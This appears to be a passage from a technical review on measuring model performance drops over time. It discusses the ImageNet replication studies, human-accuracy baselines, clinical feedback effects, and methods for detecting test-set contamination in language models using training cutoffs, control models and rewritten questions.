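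Platte and colleagues rightly call the 2.1 optimistic. It compares a lenient score in the later test with a strict score in the original test. Random guessing would also produce about half of the gain from accepting neighbours, and the typical wrong answer was four stretches away, much too far for a moved boundary to explain. For five other versions of the input, the same calculation gives a remaining loss below zero, which also suggests that it subtracts too much.

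The figures support only an upper limit of 23.4 points, which makes no allowance for neighbours. Even that may be too low. The later test included no recordings from the inaccessible tunnels, so the network couldn't mistake those places for one of the 42 classes, which raises its precision. About 18% of its predictions named inaccessible places, and these errors don't lower the score of any class still in use. The original score on the same 42 classes would be a fairer baseline than the score on all 95. Telling how much of the remaining loss is due to staleness would also require a network trained on new recordings, since the newer phone's magnetometer may simply be noisier.

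### Large input shifts with and without a loss

Many monitoring systems look for changes in the inputs because they can do so before anyone knows the right answers. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) tested how well such changes predict a drop in performance. They used PathGen-CLIP, a model trained on pairs of medical images and text, to decide whether small images of tissue contained a tumour. The baseline was three hospitals with the same type of scanner, and the new sites were two hospitals with different scanners. They compared hospitals rather than time periods, but the same problem arises when a hospital replaces its scanner.

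By two common measures, images from both new sites differed from the baseline about 25 times as much as random batches of baseline images did. By a third measure, the difference was about 130 times the usual variation at one site and 270 times at the other. An alarm based on inputs would have gone off at both sites, but the AUC fell by about 0.25 at the site where the third measure was smaller and rose by 0.03 to 0.05 at the other.

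The model's confidence was a better guide. Its predictions moved closer to 50% at the site where the AUC fell and further from 50% at the other site. Guan and Zhou checked this on 20 batches of images from each site, but batches from one hospital share a scanner and staining method, so there are effectively only two cases. A model can also be confident and wrong, such as when inputs look familiar but their correct labels have changed.

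It is also unclear from the lower AUC why the model did worse. Guan and Zhou kept the model fixed, so they didn't estimate how well a model trained on data from the difficult site could do. Koh and colleagues used mixed training on the same collection of images and recovered about half of the performance a network had lost.

### What records from real use leave open

The labels that a reference model needs can take a long time to arrive. Ji and colleagues had to wait three months after each prediction to learn whether the outcome had occurred, and for five-year cancer survival the wait is five years. In their simulation, Zhou and colleagues trained the model deployed in a given year on patients diagnosed up to that year, including patients whose five-year survival would not yet have been known. In real use, the training data would have been about five years more out of date.

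Treatment is harder to account for, because doctors who act on a useful model's predictions change the outcomes. Suppose a model flags 100 patients as likely to catch an infection, and 20 of them would do so without extra care. If doctors act on the warnings and prevent half of the infections, the records will contain only 10. The share of warnings that look correct falls from 20% to 10%, although the model is as good as before and is helping patients.

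A reference model trained on the new records doesn't solve this, because it would learn that the flagged patients have a lower risk than they would have without extra care. It could then beat the old model on those records, which would make the old model look stale. But if doctors used the new model to decide who needs extra care, some patients might lose the care that had kept them well. Ötles and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the risk scores from clinical staff, which a hospital can do during a trial but not once it starts using the model.

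## When the earlier score is too high: reused test sets and language-model cutoffs

The ID-OOD gap can also be large because the earlier score is too high. This happens when test examples, or close copies of them, influenced the training or the choice of model. The later score may then be the accurate one.

Let I be this inflation, the number of points by which the earlier score exceeds the model's accuracy on unseen examples from the same period. Then

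measured gap = I + [A(s,s) − A(t,t)] + [A(t,t) − A(s,t)]

Suppose a model scores 90% on an old test but would score 84% on unseen examples from the same period. On later data it scores 80%, and a reference model scores 83%. The model's 10-point drop consists of 6 points of inflation, 1 of difficulty and 3 of staleness. A researcher who didn't know about the inflation would subtract 83 from 90 and conclude that the later data were 7 points harder. The researcher's estimate of the staleness loss would still be right, because it doesn't depend on the earlier score.

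Contamination, where test questions end up in the training data, can inflate a score. Inflation can also build up slowly as researchers try many models on one test set and keep those that score best, partly by luck.

### A second test set for ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and by 2019 researchers had been comparing models on the same test images for almost a decade. To test whether the models had become too well adapted to those images, Benjamin Recht and three colleagues collected 10,000 new ones for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They used the same photo-sharing site, Flickr, and images uploaded at around the same time, so that changes over time should matter little. Crowd workers picked out the images that showed a given class. The researchers aimed to match the new test set to the old one on selection frequency, which is the share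 of workers who pick an image.

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. The best-fitting line was

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

By this line, a model that scores 60% on the original images loses 13.6 points on the new ones, and a model that scores 80% loses 11.4. If the newer models had improved only by adapting to the old test images, their advantage over older models should have shrunk on the new images, but it grew slightly. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder. They acknowledge that their argument can't rule out that every model's original score was inflated by the same amount.

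They also describe a simple model of difficulty that would produce this kind of pattern:

accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

Here s is a model's skill, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the images' difficulty, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. If only μ rises, the value inside Φ falls by the same amount for every model. The predictions below use a fall of 0.35, chosen to fit the published scores.

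| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Predicted new accuracy (%) | Actual new accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 42.6 | 44.0 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.8 | 61.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 66.7 | 67.0 |
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.6 | 72.2 |

A single change in difficulty therefore nearly explains all four drops. But these models learned from the same ImageNet training images, so any unfamiliar feature of the new images could have hurt them all similarly.

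The change in accuracy depended heavily on which images were chosen. When Recht and colleagues used only images that at least 70% of workers had picked, accuracy dropped by an average of 3.2 points. When they used the ten most-picked images in each class, accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that noise had biased the matching because only about ten workers had judged each image. They compare the problem to matching fair coins with trick coins that always land heads. If someone flips every coin ten times, about one fair coin in a thousand will land heads every time and seem to match the trick coins, but it will land heads only half the time after that. Flickr candidates were on average less clear than ImageNet images, so a candidate with a high measured frequency was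 more likely to have reached it by chance than an ImageNet image with the same frequency.

They work out the size of this effect in a simplified case. If the true selection frequencies follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β on Flickr and α + 1 and β in ImageNet, and n workers judge each image, the share of the new set that really follows ImageNet's distribution is

n / (n + α + β)

and the rest looks like unfiltered Flickr images. With α = β = 2, ten workers give a share of 71%, and 40 workers give 91%.

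Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers judge each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas the first study had measured 71% and 73%. After correcting for the noise, they estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point average drop remained, so about 8 points came from less clear images. The slope of the line also fell to 1.01 ± 0.09. Newer models still show no sign of losing their advantage on the new images, but that advantage no longer clearly grows. The remaining 3.6 points could include some inflation.

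### Human accuracy as a measure of difficulty

Testing people on the old and new examples can measure difficulty without training another model. If they do equally well on both, the new examples are probably not much harder, at least for people.

*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) compared models with five people who had trained for the task. Each person labelled 1,000 original images and 1,000 new ones. Many images show more than one object, so the study accepted any correct label. The changes in people's scores on the new images ranged from a 0.9-point drop to a 0.5-point gain, while models lost 5 to 8 points. One of the best models fell from 95.5% to 89.6%.

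This seems to conflict with the finding that crowd workers picked the new images less often. The five people had more help, though, with 100 example images for each class, a labelling guide and as much time as they wanted. They typically took a minute or less on 756 of the original images and 714 of the new ones. On these quick images, the same model lost 3.9 points instead of 5.9. The new images may therefore have been slightly harder for people too, with the extra time making up for it. (A difference between 756 and 714 could just about be chance.)

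The five people were all researchers on the study, and three had reviewed the test images before. They waited six months to reduce the effect of memory, and the two who hadn't seen the images lost only 0.9 and 0.7 points, so memory probably doesn't explain the result. With 1,000 images in each set, each person's change in accuracy is uncertain by about 2 points either way. Scores near 100% also leave little room to detect a change in difficulty and are affected more by label errors. *When does dough become a bagel?* examined the answers still scored as wrong for a few top ImageNet models and found that nearly half weren't mistakes.

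People and models also find different things hard. Shankar and colleagues found ten images that all five people got wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models got another 27 images wrong, 19 of which showed objects. Human accuracy therefore doesn't estimate A(t,t) for a particular kind of model, though it is a useful check on whether the later examples contain enough information.

On the yearbooks, this check would mean showing people the 32-by-32-pixel portraits from before and after 1970. Crowd workers settled the difficult labels, so people would partly be agreeing with other people's guesses. The check would make even less sense for hospital readmissions, because nobody can tell from a list of codes whether a patient will return.

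### Questions from before and after a cutoff

A language model trains on text published up to a cutoff date. If a test question came out before then, the model may have trained on it and its answer. Researchers therefore compare scores on questions published before and after the cutoff.

A model may score lower on questions written after its training cutoff because it memorised answers to the earlier ones. The later questions could also be harder, or cover things that have changed, such as a new version of a programming library. Newer training data would help with the changed subject matter. If memorisation inflated the earlier score, the drop doesn't mean that the model has lost any ability.

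In March 2023, the programmer Horace He reported that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten of the easiest pre-2021 problems on Codeforces, a programming contest site, but none of ten recent ones. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) studied this on a larger scale in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, using GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose training data mostly ended in September 2021. For each problem, they recorded the site's difficulty rating and how often the problem appeared in public code on GitHub.

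On 6,738 Codeforces problems from before the cutoff, GPT-4 did better on those that appeared more often on GitHub, even after adjusting for difficulty. Each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the count was associated with 4.5% higher odds of passing a test. This association did not appear on 1,378 later problems. Memorised answers are a better explanation than widely copied problems being easier, since in that case the association should have continued after the cutoff. The analysis seems to treat every test of a program as separate evidence, but a program often passes or fails many tests together, so the estimates are probably less precise than they look.

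Neither model solved any of 73 later puzzles from Project Euler, a mathematical programming site. This would be expected if the models had memorised answers to the earlier ones, but Roberts and colleagues say they can't rule out other changes that affected both the problems and the models' scores.

Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) compared sites and models in *LiveCodeBench*, using 511 contest problems from May 2023 to May 2024. One DeepSeek model solved about 60% of the May 2023 problems from the site LeetCode but almost none from September 2023, when DeepSeek released its first models. GPT-4o, whose official cutoff was November 2023, also did worse on LeetCode problems from that month onwards.

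The most likely explanation for the drops in DeepSeek's and GPT-4o's scores is that both had trained on the older LeetCode problems. If LeetCode's problems had become harder, other models should have done worse in the same months, but GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro, Mistral Large and the Claude 3 models showed no comparable drops. Scores on a second contest site, AtCoder, were also fairly steady for all models.

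### Comparing models with different cutoffs

The comparison between models works because they all answer the same questions. Suppose one model's cutoff falls between the old and the new questions, so it may have memorised the old ones. A control model has a cutoff before both sets, so it can't have memorised either. Its drop then estimates how much harder the new questions are:

estimated inflation = (model's old score − model's new score) − (control's old score − control's new score)

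If the model falls from 60% to 45% and the control from 50% to 42%, the estimated inflation is 15 − 8 = 7 points.

This subtraction assumes that harder questions lower both models' scores by the same number of points, which may be false if one model is much more capable. In the formula from the ImageNet study, suppose the new questions lower the value inside Φ by 0.35. A control at 50% falls to 36.3%, a loss of 13.7 points, while a model at 90% falls to 82.4%, a loss of 7.6. The estimated inflation is then −6.1 points when the true inflation is zero, so a strong model with about 6 points of real inflation could appear to have none. If the formula is right, applying the inverse of Φ to each score before subtracting corrects this error. Choosing a control with similar ability also helps.

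The control may also be out of date. If the subject matter changed between the old and new questions, the control loses accuracy for that reason too, which makes the new questions look harder than they are.

Another assumption is that the same questions are hard for both models. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) compares estimates of how difficult each question is in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, based on 99 early language models and on 606 more recent ones. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.83, where the highest attainable correlation was 0.97. Difficulty therefore carries over quite well between generations of models, but not completely.

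The ideal control would differ from the model only in its cutoff. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, came close with ChronoGPT, a family of small language models that share one design but have a different cutoff for each year. They gave each model only a date and asked whether the first estimate of US economic growth for that quarter was above 2%. The test covered 100 quarters, from 2000 to 2024.

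The ChronoGPT version with a 2011 cutoff had an AUC of 0.60 on quarters from 2012 onwards, above the 0.5 expected from pure guessing, even though it couldn't know the answers. Strong growth was more common in some periods than in others, and a model's general associations with dates can happen to match this pattern. Comparing a model's score with 0.5 would therefore exaggerate how much it remembers.

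As a control, Arunkumar and colleagues answered each question with a version of ChronoGPT from before the event. This control scored 0.48. Six of seven ordinary language models did significantly better, so they probably memorized some outcomes. However, some of them were much larger than ChronoGPT, which could also explain their higher scores. They scored 0.02 to 0.19 higher than the 2024 version of ChronoGPT, whose training data could have included every outcome, but none of these differences was significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

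The study also compared consecutive versions of the same model family on outcomes published between their two cutoffs. Only the newer version's training data could have included those outcomes, and the versions were otherwise as similar as possible. This is about the best design available, but each comparison had only 16 to 20 questions. The newer version did better in two of five comparisons, and every confidence interval was at least 0.61 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, so the results are consistent with memorization having a large effect or none.

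### New questions of the same difficulty

Another approach is to write new questions that are as hard as the old ones. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems from 2021. They commissioned 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, and matched them to the old ones by the number of steps and the size of the answers.

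Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 old problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 new ones. Other people picked out the new problem from among four old ones 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Yet some language models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems.

If the two results are treated as independent, the solving test's difference of 0.29 problems is uncertain by about 0.8 either way, so the new problems could be somewhat harder. The leading models did about equally well on both sets, which is a better reason than the solving test to doubt that they are. Models that gave the old problems a higher probability also tended to have larger drops in accuracy, as one would expect if they had memorised part of the old set.

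A model's score may not be inflated even if it trained on the test questions. Smaller Mistral models did worse on the new problems than on the old ones, but Mistral Large did not. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral removed the old problems from only its largest model's training data. More likely, the large model could solve the old problems without remembering them.

### Rewriting the old questions

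Researchers can also rewrite old questions so that a memorised answer is less useful. Rewriting may make a question harder, so they should rewrite the new questions in the same way and see whether the accuracy gap between old and new questions changes.

In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite multiple-choice questions about dated events from Wikipedia while keeping the answer options. The table gives the percentage-point change in accuracy from events before each model's cutoff to events after it.

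| Model | Original questions | Rewritten questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −7.59 | −4.99 | 2.60 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −2.65 | −0.62 | 2.03 |
| GPT-4 | −1.04 | +2.81 | 3.85 |

Rewriting improved the later score relative to the earlier one by 2 to 4 points, which suggests that the original wording had helped with the older events. GPT-4o mini still scored about 5 points lower on the later events. That drop needn't mean the earlier score was inflated, because a model can do worse on later events just because its training data ends before them.

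*Test of Time* also includes 1,643 questions that a language model generated from mathematics and physics papers over 26 months. Eight models averaged 2.2 points higher on questions from papers after their cutoffs than on those from earlier papers, possibly because more recent papers contained easier results. When models instead had to fill in missing words from the abstracts of such papers, accuracy usually fell after the cutoff. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 45.1% to 41.5%.

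Remembering the exact text helps a model answer the fill-in questions, but these questions may also become harder as researchers adopt new terms. Rewriting contest problems from *LiveCodeBench* is a better test, because the same program solves both the original and the rewritten problem. The clear drop for GPT-4 and GPT-4o disappeared after rewriting.

A flat score doesn't prove that a model is free of contamination. In a test on 40 papers known to be in one model's training data, a method for tracing influential training documents ranked the right paper first for 77.5% of fill-in questions but only 17.5% of generated ones. The model had trained on the papers behind both kinds of question, but the generated questions depended on them less directly.

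### Results for newer models

Recent tests of newer models often find no sudden drop at the cutoff. *InteractBench* (2026), a set of programming problems, reports only gradual changes for six models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. But its graph shows the average score on all problems from a given year *or later*, which can hide a drop. Suppose a model scores 80% in each of four years and 60% in each of the next two, with equally many problems in every year. The graph would show 73%, 72%, 70%, 67%, 60% and 60%, so a sudden 20-point drop would look like a gradual decline with no step larger than 7 points.

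*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) also found no consistent drop in scores on recent exams. Several models did about as well on the 2025 exams as on those from 2020 to 2024, and the 2026 exams didn't stand out either. This makes large inflation of the earlier scores less likely, but easier recent exams could hide it.

Contamination is a clearer concern with forecasting questions, because a model's training data may include the outcomes. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) ranked models on 208 questions and again on 94 whose outcomes couldn't have been in the training data. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.53, and Claude Opus fell from second to ninth. However, 46 of the 94 questions weren't among the original 208, and rankings on only 94 questions are noisy, so contamination may not explain all of the change.

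The most direct way to measure inflation is to train the same model with and without the test questions and compare the two versions' scores on that test. Neither difficulty nor general ability can then explain a difference. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open language model, compared two matched training runs, one with test material removed. Removing it lowered scores substantially on some tests and made no difference on others, such as a set of LeetCode problems that the model could hardly solve either way. The removed material also included the tests' official training examples, more than 60,000 of them for one reading test, so some of the lost accuracy may be real skill that the model would have learned legitimately from those examples.

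*The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which models trained on five copies of a test early in a training run. Their advantage faded as they trained on other text, but it returned after post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to carry out tasks. The contaminated versions then led by more than 2% on mathematics and programming tests in all but one case. A check for inflation before post-training could therefore find nothing, even if the finished model's score is too high.
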